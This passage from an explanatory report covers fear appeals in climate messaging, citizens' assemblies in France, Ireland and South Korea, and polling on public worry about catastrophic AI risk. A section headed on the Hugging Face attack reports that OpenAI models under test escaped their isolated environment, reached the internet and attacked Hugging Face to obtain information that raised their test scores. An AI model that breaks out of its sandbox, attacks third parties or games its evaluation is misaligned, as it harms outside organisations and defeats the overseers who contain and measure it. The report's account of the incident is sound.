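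So efficacy helps, as Witte predicted. She also expected people to respond with avoidance when efficacy was absent, but no harmful effect showed up on average. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), however, reviewed only the few experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour, and found that raising the threat worked only when efficacy was high. These studies are also only distantly relevant to climate warnings. Most concerned health, where people can often protect themselves, and the appeals worked better for things people do once, such as having a test, than for things they must keep doing.

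For their 2009 article *"Fear Won't Do It"*, Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole used interviews, group discussions and surveys to study how people in Britain responded to pictures and symbols of climate change. Frightening images caught people's attention and made the problem seem important, but they also tended to make it seem distant and leave people feeling powerless. Images connected with everyday life made people feel more capable of acting. O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole concluded that fear is generally a poor way to get people personally involved.

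Communicators have quoted the title of O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole's "Fear Won't Do It" far more confidently than the evidence allows. The samples were small, and the research recorded how people felt about images, not whether they later did anything. A person can feel helpless looking at a picture of a drought and still vote for a carbon tax. The finding is best read as a trade-off, since the same image may make a problem seem more important while making people feel less able to affect it.

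A much larger experiment also found a trade-off. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested eleven ways of encouraging climate action, including a deliberately gloomy account of the consequences of climate change, on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Each person received one of the eleven or none. The researchers then measured whether people believed climate change was a serious threat, supported policies against it, and would share information about it on social media. They also tested whether people would make an effort by offering them a tedious task, picking out certain numbers from pages of numbers, and paying for a tree for each page completed.

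The gloomy text raised willingness to share by 12.1%, the largest effect of any approach on any outcome. But people who read it planted fewer trees than people who had read no such text. Other approaches did slightly better on other measures. Writing a letter for a child to read in the future raised support for policies by 2.6%, and making climate change seem closer to home raised belief by 2.3%. No approach increased tree planting, and most of the gains came from people who were not sceptical to begin with.

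Gloom may not be the reason participants planted fewer trees. Several less gloomy approaches also reduced planting, and all of them took up time, so some participants may just have been tired of the survey by the time they had to sort numbers. Sorting numbers is also unlike joining a campaign or voting. It is safer to conclude that a widely shared warning doesn't necessarily lead people to act. Sharing a message takes a second, and the message that people in this experiment were most eager to share did not make them work harder at the sorting task.

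### Worried, but about other things first

Many Americans worry about global warming, but fewer consider it a top priority for the government. In Gallup's surveys since 1989, about half of Americans or more have nearly always said they worried about it at least a fair amount. But when the Pew Research Center asked Americans in January 2009 which of 20 issues should be a top priority for the government, global warming came last, at 30%. In January 2023, climate change ranked 17th out of 21, at 37%.

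Many people worried about climate change, but few ranked it among their top concerns. It is easy to say yes when asked about worry alone, whereas a ranking requires people to weigh climate change against wages, hospitals and crime. Someone can sincerely want lower emissions and still vote on the price of food. A politician who sees both results can tell that most voters would welcome action on climate change and few would punish inaction, while the workers and companies who stand to lose from action would notice it at once.

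Stecuła and colleagues report that most people who are worried or alarmed about climate change don't discuss it with friends and family, mainly because they wrongly think that others don't care. Their silence then reinforces the same mistaken belief in the people around them. Outsiders can misread these people as easily as they can misread the farmers near Sellafield.

The importance people give to climate change can rise quickly. In Germany, after months of school strikes, voters in the May 2019 European election named climate and the environment as the issue that mattered most to them, and the Greens came second with 20.5%. Events can lower it just as quickly, as the war and recession did in Brulle and colleagues' data. Even when climate ranks high, a government can't tell from the ranking which taxes or restrictions people would accept. Ireland, France and Britain have each put that question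 to a citizens' assembly.

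## What has public deliberation achieved, and where has it failed?

France's government set up a citizens' assembly on climate change after policies it had made without one led to protests. Starting in November 2018, protesters in yellow vests occupied roundabouts for months over a planned rise in the carbon tax, a lower speed limit on country roads and tax cuts for the rich. President Emmanuel Macron then promised to ask 150 citizens chosen by lot how to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions to at least 40% below the 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice".

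Mehr Demokratie's *Impacts of citizens' assemblies* cites an OECD count of more than 700 mini-publics worldwide since 2004. Their organisers hope that ordinary people who have time, evidence and a chance to talk with opponents will reach better judgements than a poll would record. Mini-publics also test information more fairly than a leaflet does, because participants can question the people who supply it.

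### How a mini-public works

Whoever sets the question for a public deliberation can rule out some of the answers. At France's citizens' convention on climate, a governance committee drawn from think tanks, unions, business and universities divided the members into groups on housing, work, transport, food and consumption. Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022), who observed the proceedings, point out in *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy* that all five topics concern how people use energy, so the convention hardly discussed how France should produce it, including the role of nuclear power.

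Members can narrow the agenda too. At the first session, 72 of the 136 who answered a survey supported a higher carbon tax. At the second, a few members angrily interrupted economists who had come to discuss the tax, saying they were not there to make up for the government's failings. Nobody raised the subject again. By the last session, 57% of those voting wanted to wait five years before discussing an increase.

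Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that citizens' assemblies are well placed to judge how much risk a society should bear but badly placed to diagnose a technical fault.

The organisers then recruit members by lottery. The French organisers generated 300,000 random phone numbers, reached 11,400 people, and chose 190 who were willing to take part and who together matched the population by age, sex, education, region, type of settlement and job. Only the invitations are random, and people who care about the subject are more likely to accept. The French members resembled the public in their general politics but were more concerned about the environment and more trusting of other people. Britain's climate assembly reduced this problem by adding a quota for attitudes to climate change.

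Ireland's assembly on abortion had no such quota. A polling company knocked on doors to find 99 members who matched the population by sex, age, class and region, and excluded anyone who had campaigned on the issue or intended to. *When mini-publics and maxi-publics coincide* (Farrell, Suiter and colleagues, 2020) reports that only 9% of members wanted to keep the constitutional ban, compared with 23% in a national survey. Farrell and colleagues suspect that opponents of abortion stayed away because heavy press coverage made them feel outnumbered. The organisers did not let the researchers ask about abortion until the third of five weekends, so some members may have changed their minds by then. But a related question about changing the constitution, which the researchers could ask from the start, showed a similar imbalance.

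Panel members receive a briefing before they meet, and because it can mislead by what it omits, organisers often let both sides check it. South Korea went further in 2017, when a panel considered whether to finish two nuclear reactors. According to the case library Participedia, each member received a 70-page book with chapters on procedure and background by the organising committee, one chapter by supporters of the reactors and one by opponents.

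The French convention handled its expert hearings rather carelessly. Giraudet and colleagues report that the organisers often did not explain why they had invited a particular speaker, or distinguish academics from advocates. Experts with different views took turns to speak but had no chance to challenge each other's evidence. Some of the technical advisers pushed for measures they liked, and a co-chair of the governance committee, which was supposed to run the process, spoke as an expert.

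Most deliberation happens in small groups. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a group that leans one way tends to become more extreme during discussion, because its members hear more arguments for that side and want each other's approval. Organisers try to prevent this by mixing people at random and training moderators to bring out both sides. In *deliberative polling*, a method devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, participants give their final views in a confidential questionnaire and never vote in front of each other. The organisers then compare these answers with the ones participants gave in a questionnaire at the start.

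Citizens' assemblies usually write recommendations and vote on them, which gives whoever designs the ballot some influence. The French members learned the voting rules only hours beforehand, and had to accept or reject related measures together in blocks. Only one of their 150 measures had a block to itself. All but one of the 44 blocks passed, most with at least 85% of the vote. Members could not reject one measure without rejecting the rest of its block, so these majorities probably overstate the agreement.

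The sponsor should also say beforehand what it will do with the result. Participants in Britain's GM Nation? debate suspected that ministers would do little with the debate's results. Macron promised to send the French proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or to the government, and lawyers helped the members draft them as legislation. The South Korean president promised to respect his panel's verdict.

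### Do participants change their minds?

The most thorough test is America in One Room, a deliberative poll that brought 526 registered voters from across the United States to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the event. In groups of about 13, participants discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They also questioned panels of opposing experts. They rated each proposal from 0 to 10 before and after the weekend. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions at about the same times but received no briefing and did not meet.

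Fishkin and colleagues concentrated on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most sharply. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on 22 of them, and on 20 the change was statistically significant when compared with the control group, whose opinions hardly moved. These were some of the largest shifts:

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
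| Make undocumented immigrants leave before applying to return | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |

Republicans moved towards the Democrats on immigration, while on the economy mostly Democrats moved, partly because they worried about the cost. This makes it unlikely that slanted materials pushed everyone in one political direction. However, the parties ended slightly further apart on the Green New Deal, a plan for heavy public investment in renewable energy.

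Participants also came to like their political opponents more. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' feelings towards Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' feelings towards Democrats rose from 20 to 35. These ratings were still low, but the control group's did not rise.

On all 26 proposals, participants who had started at 0 or 10 became more moderate. Part of this is an artefact, since someone at the end of a scale can move only inwards. But the participants moved significantly more than people in the control group who had also started at 0 or 10.

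The experiment cannot show which part of the weekend mattered. Participants got balanced information, a moderator, experts to question and three days with people they had expected to dislike. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier deliberative polls in which people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. This matches the experience with leaflets on GM food and suggests that discussion accounts for much of the change. People willing to spend a weekend in Dallas discussing politics with strangers may also be easier to persuade than those who would refuse.

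It is also unclear how long the effects lasted. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed both groups about a year later and found significant differences in how they intended to vote (*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*). But PolicyEd's teaching material on the experiment (2022) says that participants ultimately went back to their old views, though they were still more likely to take part in civic life.

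Opinion moved less in Ireland because most members already favoured reform. Those who changed their views had mainly been undecided, and they mostly moved towards allowing abortion. Members without a university degree moved more than graduates. There was no control group, so the national debate at the time could account for some of the change.

The French members did respond to facts. Many said publicly that an introductory talk by the climate scientist Valérie Masson-Delmotte had radically changed their attitude to climate change. Of the 65 who answered a survey at the final session, 92% named outside experts among the main influences on their opinions. Deliberation evidently does not replace expertise and may make people readier to use it. Time also seems to help. *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations* (2025) compared 22 mini-publics and found that participants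 reasoned better when organisers combined early group-building activities with a prolonged process.

### What did governments do with the answers?

South Korea's panel had the clearest effect on a decision. President Moon Jae-in had said he would cancel Shin-Kori 5 and 6, two reactors near Busan that were nearly 30% complete and had cost about $1.4 billion. His government paused construction and handed the question to an independent committee. According to The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017), the committee surveyed about 20,000 people by phone and then drew a panel of 500. Of these, 471 completed a month of reading, lectures and discussion.

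The panel voted by 59.5% to 40.5% to finish the two half-built reactors (Jung, 2017, *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project*). The committee's chairman said that many people in their twenties and thirties had changed their views. Yet 53.2% of the panel wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power, while 35.5% wanted no change and only 9.7% wanted more, according to Power Magazine. A simple poll for or against nuclear power would have missed the difference between members' views on the two reactors and on the industry's future.

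Moon resumed construction. Few sponsors have accepted an answer so far from what they wanted, but this one may have been easy to accept because cancelling would have wasted the money already spent, and the panel gave Moon a respectable way out of an expensive promise. The result also left room for the rest of his policy of reducing nuclear power. It was hard to ignore because the question was narrow, the panel had a deadline, and Moon had committed in advance to following its decision.

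Ireland's assembly considered abortion, a question politicians had avoided for years. A constitutional amendment approved by 66.9% of voters in 1983 gave a fetus an explicit right to life and in effect banned abortion. In April 2017 the assembly recommended allowing parliament to legislate for abortion. According to The Gazette, members voted 64% to 36% for no restrictions in early pregnancy. The proposal surprised commentators, and some complained that it did not represent the public. A parliamentary committee largely followed it, and in May 2018 66.4% of voters chose to repeal the amendment, almost exactly reversing the 1983 result.

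The assembly did not create that majority. An average of 65% had favoured change across thirteen national polls before the referendum. The government had also needed the vote of an independent member of parliament who insisted on action. The IACL-AIDC Blog's *The Citizens' Assembly and the Disciplining of Activist Demands* (2018) argues that politicians, rather than voters, needed persuading, and that the assembly gave them information they found persuasive. This is plausible, because politicians who remembered the bitter campaign of 1983 could see that a cross-section of citizens had discussed abortion for five weekends and reached a clear conclusion.

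*Deliberation and Policy-Making* distinguishes several effects a mini-public may have: the decision may match its recommendations, policymakers may consider them, or the way government works may change. A match is the easiest effect to measure but also the easiest to misread, because it doesn't show that the mini-public caused the decision. Ireland's result matched almost perfectly, but parliament might have reached a similar policy on its own, perhaps later and in a more cautious form.

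In France the match was much worse. A week after the final session in June 2020, Macron accepted 146 of the 149 proposals, rejecting a 4% tax on company dividends, a lower motorway speed limit and a change to the constitution's preamble. Officials then cut back the accepted proposals as they turned them into law, and DW reported that the climate bill contained fewer than half of them. One member, the architect William Aucant, complained that the government "just picked what they wanted". The government's own study estimated that its measures would achieve between half and two-thirds of the emissions target, and the country's independent climate council thought even that estimate was too high.

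In February 2021 the members met again to grade the result out of 10. Fewer than a hundred cast a valid vote on each question:

| Question | Average grade |
|---|---|
| The government's follow-up | 3.3 |
| Whether the follow-up would meet the target fairly | 2.5 |
| The convention's contribution to limiting climate change | 6.0 |
| How far citizens' assemblies can improve democratic life | 7.6 |

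About twenty members scored the government zero on almost everything, including measures it had largely adopted, so the average scores partly reflect a protest. Even so, the members still believed in assemblies after they had lost faith in their sponsor.

The French climate convention's record looks better over a longer period. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*, found that France had implemented 20% of the recommendations as written and another 51% in modified form. Some of the recommendations had not been part of the political debate before the convention. The government responded more to detailed proposals and preferred incentives to regulation. So critics were right that it cherry-picked, though it adopted more than they expected. How far the convention succeeded depends on whether the modified measures were sensible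 corrections or weak substitutes.

An elected government is entitled to refuse a panel's advice, and Macron was wrong to promise that he would not. Courant (2021), in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate*, treats the convention as a warning against promises that a state cannot keep. Macron could have promised to answer every proposal publicly, with reasons, which would have been less exciting but much easier to honour.

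### Does the wider public take any notice?

Elkink, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *The Death of Conservative Ireland?*, analysed an exit poll from Ireland's abortion referendum in which 771 voters judged three statements about the citizens' assembly as true or false. Each correct answer was associated with about 40% higher odds of voting Yes, even among people with the same age, religion, party and views on abortion. Trusting the assembly made no difference. Elkink and colleagues take the link between knowledge of the assembly and voting Yes as evidence that the assembly influenced voters.

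The evidence is weaker than it looks, because voters who knew about the assembly probably knew more about politics generally, and the poll's design did not allow researchers to adjust for that. One of the three statements was the false claim that only people who favoured repeal had taken part. A No voter who suspected that the government had stacked the assembly would get this wrong, so the test measured suspicion as well as knowledge. Age and religion mattered far more than whatever the assembly contributed. Among voters under 25, 87% voted Yes, compared with 30% of those over 75.

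Most people had not heard of the French convention when Giraudet and colleagues surveyed about a thousand people in the spring of 2020 and another thousand that autumn, though awareness rose from 22% to 42%. Most of those who knew of it in the autumn doubted that its members were representative. Yet at least 65% supported each of the measures proposed for a referendum, so people seem to have liked the proposals better than the panel. Only 28% were confident that randomly chosen citizens could deliberate productively on complex issues, but 63% wanted a permanent assembly of such citizens with a veto over laws, perhaps because they trusted parliament even less.

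The convention did little to reach these people. Its website collected about 3,400 public suggestions, but the members used almost none of them because they already had more material than they could read. Carnegie Endowment (2020) compared the French and British climate assemblies and concluded that such bodies can help but need to start a genuine debate across society.

Reviews of the research are cautious. In *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy*, van der Does and Jacquet examined 60 studies published from 1999 to 2018 and found that the evidence for most effects on the wider public and most long-term effects on participants "remains tentative". Mehr Demokratie, by contrast, reports "consistent evidence" that merely learning about an assembly raises people's trust in government and in each other. It may be relying on newer studies, but it also campaigns for more direct citizen participation.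 On climate, *The Impact of Deliberative Mini-Publics* (2025) reviewed 121 articles and found gaps in research on how mini-publics affect justice, accountability and expertise.

The case for deliberation is therefore strongest when it rests on short-term effects on the people who take part. Deliberation has also influenced policy, but that influence depends on the sponsor, and researchers have to infer it from a few prominent cases. Nobody has yet shown that a panel of about a hundred people reliably changes the views of the wider public.

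### Do mini-publics bypass everyone else?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks citizens' panels should not stand in for the public. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that citizens govern themselves only if they can endorse the laws they live under for their own reasons, which they cannot do by deferring to a panel whose discussions they did not share. Choosing the panel by lot does not solve the problem. Its members may resemble the public when they arrive, but if deliberation changes their minds, they no longer resemble the people who have not been through it. If it does not change their minds, an ordinary poll would have given the same answer.

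The French members unintentionally supported Lafont's case. The prime minister had allowed them to ask for referendums on their proposals, but majorities of 60% to 80% rejected a referendum on nearly every one. Members commonly argued that the public would be less "enlightened" than the members had become. Others expected people to vote for or against Macron instead of the measures, or dreaded having to campaign.

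One reply is to combine an assembly with a referendum, as Ireland did, so that the panel prepares the question and all voters decide it. This works well for a question like abortion but badly for the French assembly's 149 measures on housing, food and transport. Another reply is that people already rely on the judgement of doctors, parties and friends, and that a panel of ordinary citizens with no interest to promote is a better guide than most. But voters can't rely on a panel they don't know about, and most of the French public had not heard of their country's assembly.

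Lafont's objection applies most to panels that decide and least to those that advise. She accepts mini-publics that help citizens challenge official policy or start a wider debate. South Korea's panel is the hard case because the president had agreed to accept its verdict. This gave the panel more direct influence on policy than the others had, but it also meant that 471 people in effect decided the matter for some fifty million.

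### Is engagement staged to win trust?

Brian Wynne, who had advised the House of Lords committee that called for dialogue in 2000, criticised the engagement that followed. In *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science* (2006), he argued that institutions had abandoned the deficit model in name but kept reinventing it. They used to think the public lacked knowledge and now thought it lacked trust, which engagement would supply, so they still saw the fault as the public's. They invited people to discuss the risks of a technology but not the institutions' own habits and assumptions, which might be why people distrusted them.

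Some of the evidence supports him. The organisers of France's convention left energy production largely off the agenda, and some people in the national survey dismissed the convention as "a government communication operation". Supporters of assemblies, such as Mehr Demokratie, still list higher trust in government as a benefit without asking whether the government has earned it.

But Wynne's criticism does not fit every case. A government that only wanted to look responsive would be unlikely to bind itself to a panel that might overturn its policy, as Moon did. The French members rejected one agenda item and added others, including a proposal to make serious environmental damage a crime. Engagement is more than a performance when participants can change the question and the result can go against the sponsor. Even then, the sponsor usually chooses the subject and is unlikely to offer its own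 conduct for deliberation.

### Are they worth the money?

The French convention cost €6.7 million, or about €42,000 per participant, compared with a planned €4.5 million. Its technical advisers expected its proposals to cost around €6 billion a year, about nine hundred times the cost of the convention. If the government wants to know what people would accept, spending a small fraction of that to find out seems reasonable.

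Pausing a project while a citizens' panel deliberates can cost more than the panel itself. World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units* reports that the company building Shin-Kori 5 and 6 expected to spend about 100 billion won ($88 million) during the three-month pause on maintaining the equipment and site alone.

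## What does the public already believe about catastrophic AI risk?

Three national polls in September 2026 found that most Americans were worried that AI could do grave harm. By then, OpenAI had disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test, and the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development. Someone who follows the deficit model would wrongly assume that Americans are calm about AI because nobody has told them about the danger.

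### Three American polls

In an online survey of 2,064 adults by the research firm Public First for Politico on 13–15 September, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. This included 17% who thought it "almost certain", 20% who called the risk significant and 26% who called it moderate, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

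A CBS News poll published on 18 September, *Will AI harm humans?*, found that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people, although they are hopeful about what AI will do for science.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% had little or no concern. When asked to choose, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. Some of the 73% who were concerned about human survival may therefore have been thinking of terrorists or governments rather than AI that nobody can control.

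The polls also asked how fast AI development should go, and the answers depended on the options offered. Politico's poll asked people to choose between pausing development, because AI is already "good enough", and continuing it. They preferred a pause by 48% to 31%. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% chose to slow down. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News likewise found that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it. A politician who cites Politico's 48% as support for a halt is probably counting many people who would accept a slowdown.

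### What people mean by "concerned"

In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 46% said they were very or somewhat concerned. The same month, Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked 2,444 American adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Only 9% thought it at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty.

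Newer polls vary just as much. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters, conducted from 29 May to 3 June 2026, that asked about likelihood. The Existential Risk Observatory has tracked awareness of the danger since December 2022. Without mentioning AI, it asks people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century, then counts how many people mention AI, robots or computers.

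| What Americans said | Share |
|---|---|
| They are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction (unprompted) | 34% |
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |

These figures are compatible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in twenty has good reason to be concerned and may well call the risk moderate, but would not call extinction likely. Campaigners can therefore cite 73% and sceptics 27%, both from real polls.

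The answer options also affect how much concern a survey finds. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reports that 85% of 1,509 Americans were concerned about this in the summer of 2025. They could choose extremely, very, somewhat or not at all concerned. "Somewhat" was the mildest level of concern available, so the 85% includes people who felt only slightly uneasy.

Taking the strongest answers literally would also be a mistake. Few specialists think extinction is almost certain, and if 17% of Americans really did, more of them would presumably treat AI as an urgent political issue. Some respondents probably chose the most extreme answer to show how much they dislike AI, just as some Nevadans may have told pollsters they were "less supportive" of a nuclear waste repository they had never supported.

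### Britain and other countries

Britons answer much as Americans do. In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% of 1,287 British adults were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, including 29% who were very concerned. But when Rethink Priorities surveyed Britons about major risks, only 9% named AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear weapons and 37% for pandemics. Many people evidently worry about AI when asked about it, but don't think of it first.

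King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that seven in ten of the British public were also worried about the economic effects of AI, and that one in five expected it to cause civil unrest.

Opinion is less settled in much of continental Europe. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports that 41% to 45% of people in Hungary, Italy, France, Poland and Germany gave a neutral or "don't know" answer about the merits of AI. YouGov found *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that a median of 34% of adults across 25 countries had heard a lot about AI, 47% a little and 14% nothing. None of these surveys asked about catastrophe, and the American and British figures are a poor guide to what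 Hungarians or Nigerians think about it.

### Are the parties dividing over AI?

In a 2023 experiment on workers, Margalit and Raviv found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans, but thought this might not last. YouGov's polling suggests they were right to be cautious. According to its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending the human race rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

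The partisan gap was similar on a broader question. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll from 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

Other evidence points to less division. *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and concluded that AI was not a polarised issue, although trust in scientists differed by party. In the same month, Travis M., writing for the research group Clearer Thinking, found that political alignment had no significant effect on people's overall concern. The division may have grown since then. People may also be more divided over extinction than over AI in general, or differ more in how strongly they feel than in whether they are concerned at all.

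The partisan gap over AI opened differently from the one over climate change. Republicans became less worried about the climate when their leaders began to question the danger. On AI, liberals have become more worried since 2023, while conservatives are about as worried as they were then. Neither major party's voters reject the warnings as a group. In Politico's poll, 60% of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters. Among Trump's voters, 44% wanted a pause in development, while 31% of all adults wanted it to continue.

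The YouGov trend does not show why liberals changed. They may be reacting to Trump, who has dismissed warnings of extinction, in which case voters are starting to take cues on AI from party leaders, as they did on climate change in the 2000s. Or they may have become warier of technology companies for other reasons. YouGov also did not follow the same people over time, and those who call themselves liberal in 2026 are not quite the same people as in 2023. Conservatives could still turn against the warnings if they come to associate them with Democrats.

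### Worried, but voting on other things

In Jain's survey, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. 25% of all voters expected extinction but did not rank AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. So only about 7% of those who expected extinction ranked AI in their top two issues, hardly more than the 6% of voters overall.

Jain's headline that these voters "don't care" is a little unfair. People could name only two issues, and someone struggling to pay the rent may reasonably name that first. They may also lack a sense of efficacy, seeing nothing that a vote could do about AI. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a quarter of Americans firmly believe their own death is approaching. When Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 adults in early 2025, 37% said they worried about AI only a little and 19%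 not at all.

In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for responsible AI, surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a concern. Seismic's announcement, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), however, said that concern about AI was about to become mainstream because people thought it would worsen things they already cared about. Some 60% were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about mass unemployment.

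An online post about the survey was probably wrong to claim that concern about losing control of AI had halved. Trippenbach and colleagues, some of whom work for Seismic, describe such concern as "holding steady" at around 60% in various polls, including Seismic's own. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public, so a collapse in concern would have strongly supported their case, but they don't mention one. A survey from a single month also can't show a fall by itself.

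AI has since risen in the rankings. Gizmodo's *Americans recognize AI as a wealth inequality machine, pollsters find* describes a US survey in which AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues, already ahead of guns, abortion and climate change, but had gained more importance over the past year than any other issue. GZERO Media (2026) reports a Public First survey, published in June, of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third put the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security.

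A third is far more than 6%, but the polls asked different questions. Public First asked about the next five years, while Jain's poll asked people to pick their two main issues. People may well see AI as the next big problem but worry more about current ones. In June 2026, the issues Britons named most often were still the cost of living (88%), the health service (78%) and the economy (70%), according to Britain's official statistics agency, ONS (2026).

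### The attack on Hugging Face

Some people who worry about AI have long expected that a visible accident would change public opinion. An incident in July 2026 tested this expectation. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit vulnerable software in an isolated environment. The models escaped, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that they obtained information there that raised their test scores.

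Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an unusually automated attack. It had already reported the attack to the police but did not know who was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried it out. The immediate damage was limited, but many observers called the attack a "warning shot", because researchers had worried for years about AI systems escaping control. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had escaped from such environments before.

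OpenAI had no legal duty to tell anyone. According to Booth, laws in California and New York require large AI companies to disclose a safety incident only if it could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. The public's knowledge of smaller failures depends largely on what the companies choose to reveal.

Polling shows little sign that the attack changed how Americans feel about AI in their own lives. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In September the figure was 53%. This is the clearest before-and-after comparison available, but it isn't very good for measuring fear of catastrophe, since people can fear for human survival and still find a chatbot useful. Quinnipiac's 73% has no equivalent from March, and any change by September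 could also have come from the company leaders' warnings that month.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides a good baseline because its survey of 1,320 adults ran from 16 June to 19 July, ending two days before OpenAI's disclosure. It found that 39% expected AI to affect the country negatively over the next ten years, and 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate it. Neither figure had changed significantly since the spring, but opposition to new data centres in people's own area had risen from 49% to 61%. Residents can see a data centre and try to stop it, much as they can with a nuclear waste repository.

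### How AI compares with the earlier cases

| | GM food | Nuclear waste | Climate change | Catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who warns? | Campaigners and a few scientists | Residents, local politicians and environmental groups | Most climate scientists | Some AI researchers and heads of AI companies |
| Who reassures? | Governments, companies and most scientists | Governments, the nuclear industry and most specialists | Fossil fuel companies and some politicians | Other AI researchers and some politicians |
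| Who benefits? | Mainly seed companies and farmers | Users of nuclear power, often far away | Fuel companies and almost everyone who uses fuel | AI companies, their investors and users |
| Who can opt out? | Shoppers, if the food has a label | Communities with a veto | Nobody | Nobody |
| Do experts agree? | Largely, that approved foods are safe | Largely, that deep disposal is safe | Almost entirely, that humans cause warming | No, they differ widely on how likely catastrophe is |

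Many people doubt that they will gain much from AI, as many did with GM food. But in the three earlier cases, the companies that profited mostly reassured the public, whereas some of the loudest warnings about AI come from the people who build it. This gives the public a new reason for suspicion.

### Is the public simply unaware?

Few people in the United States and Britain give catastrophic AI risk priority over other issues, and this is a bigger obstacle than lack of awareness. In the Annenberg survey, 76% of Americans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. Large majorities in both countries say they are concerned about a threat to humanity from AI, and a third of Americans name AI as a likely cause of extinction without being prompted. Telling these people that some experts fear a catastrophe would mostly repeat what they have already heard. Basic information could matter more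 in countries where many people have heard little about AI.

Experts are sometimes less worried about AI than the public is. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* reports that 73% of AI experts expect AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the American public. Someone could share the experts' optimism about work and still fear a catastrophe, so teaching the public to think like experts might make them less worried about some risks and more worried about others.

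Public understanding of AI risk has at least one specific gap. *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI* reports that people in Seismic's five countries expected AI's greatest benefit to be in biosecurity and preventing pandemics. AI may well help there, but many specialists also worry that it could help someone create a pandemic. Explaining that danger would give people who have heard only about the benefit relevant new information.

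## How do people respond to warnings of AI catastrophe?

Many people already worry about AI, but few rank it as their top concern. Campaigners might therefore use a warning to convince people who doubt the danger, or to get people who already accept it to act. Researchers have mostly tested whether warnings change beliefs, and usually found that they do, at least slightly and in the short run. But when researchers compared extinction with other harms of AI as a reason to act, extinction came last.

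### Do warnings of extinction distract people from present harms?

Some critics fear that warnings of extinction will distract the public from the harms AI already causes. AI systems reproduce social biases, and people use them to spread misinformation and make fake pornography. The critics argue that this distraction would benefit technology companies.

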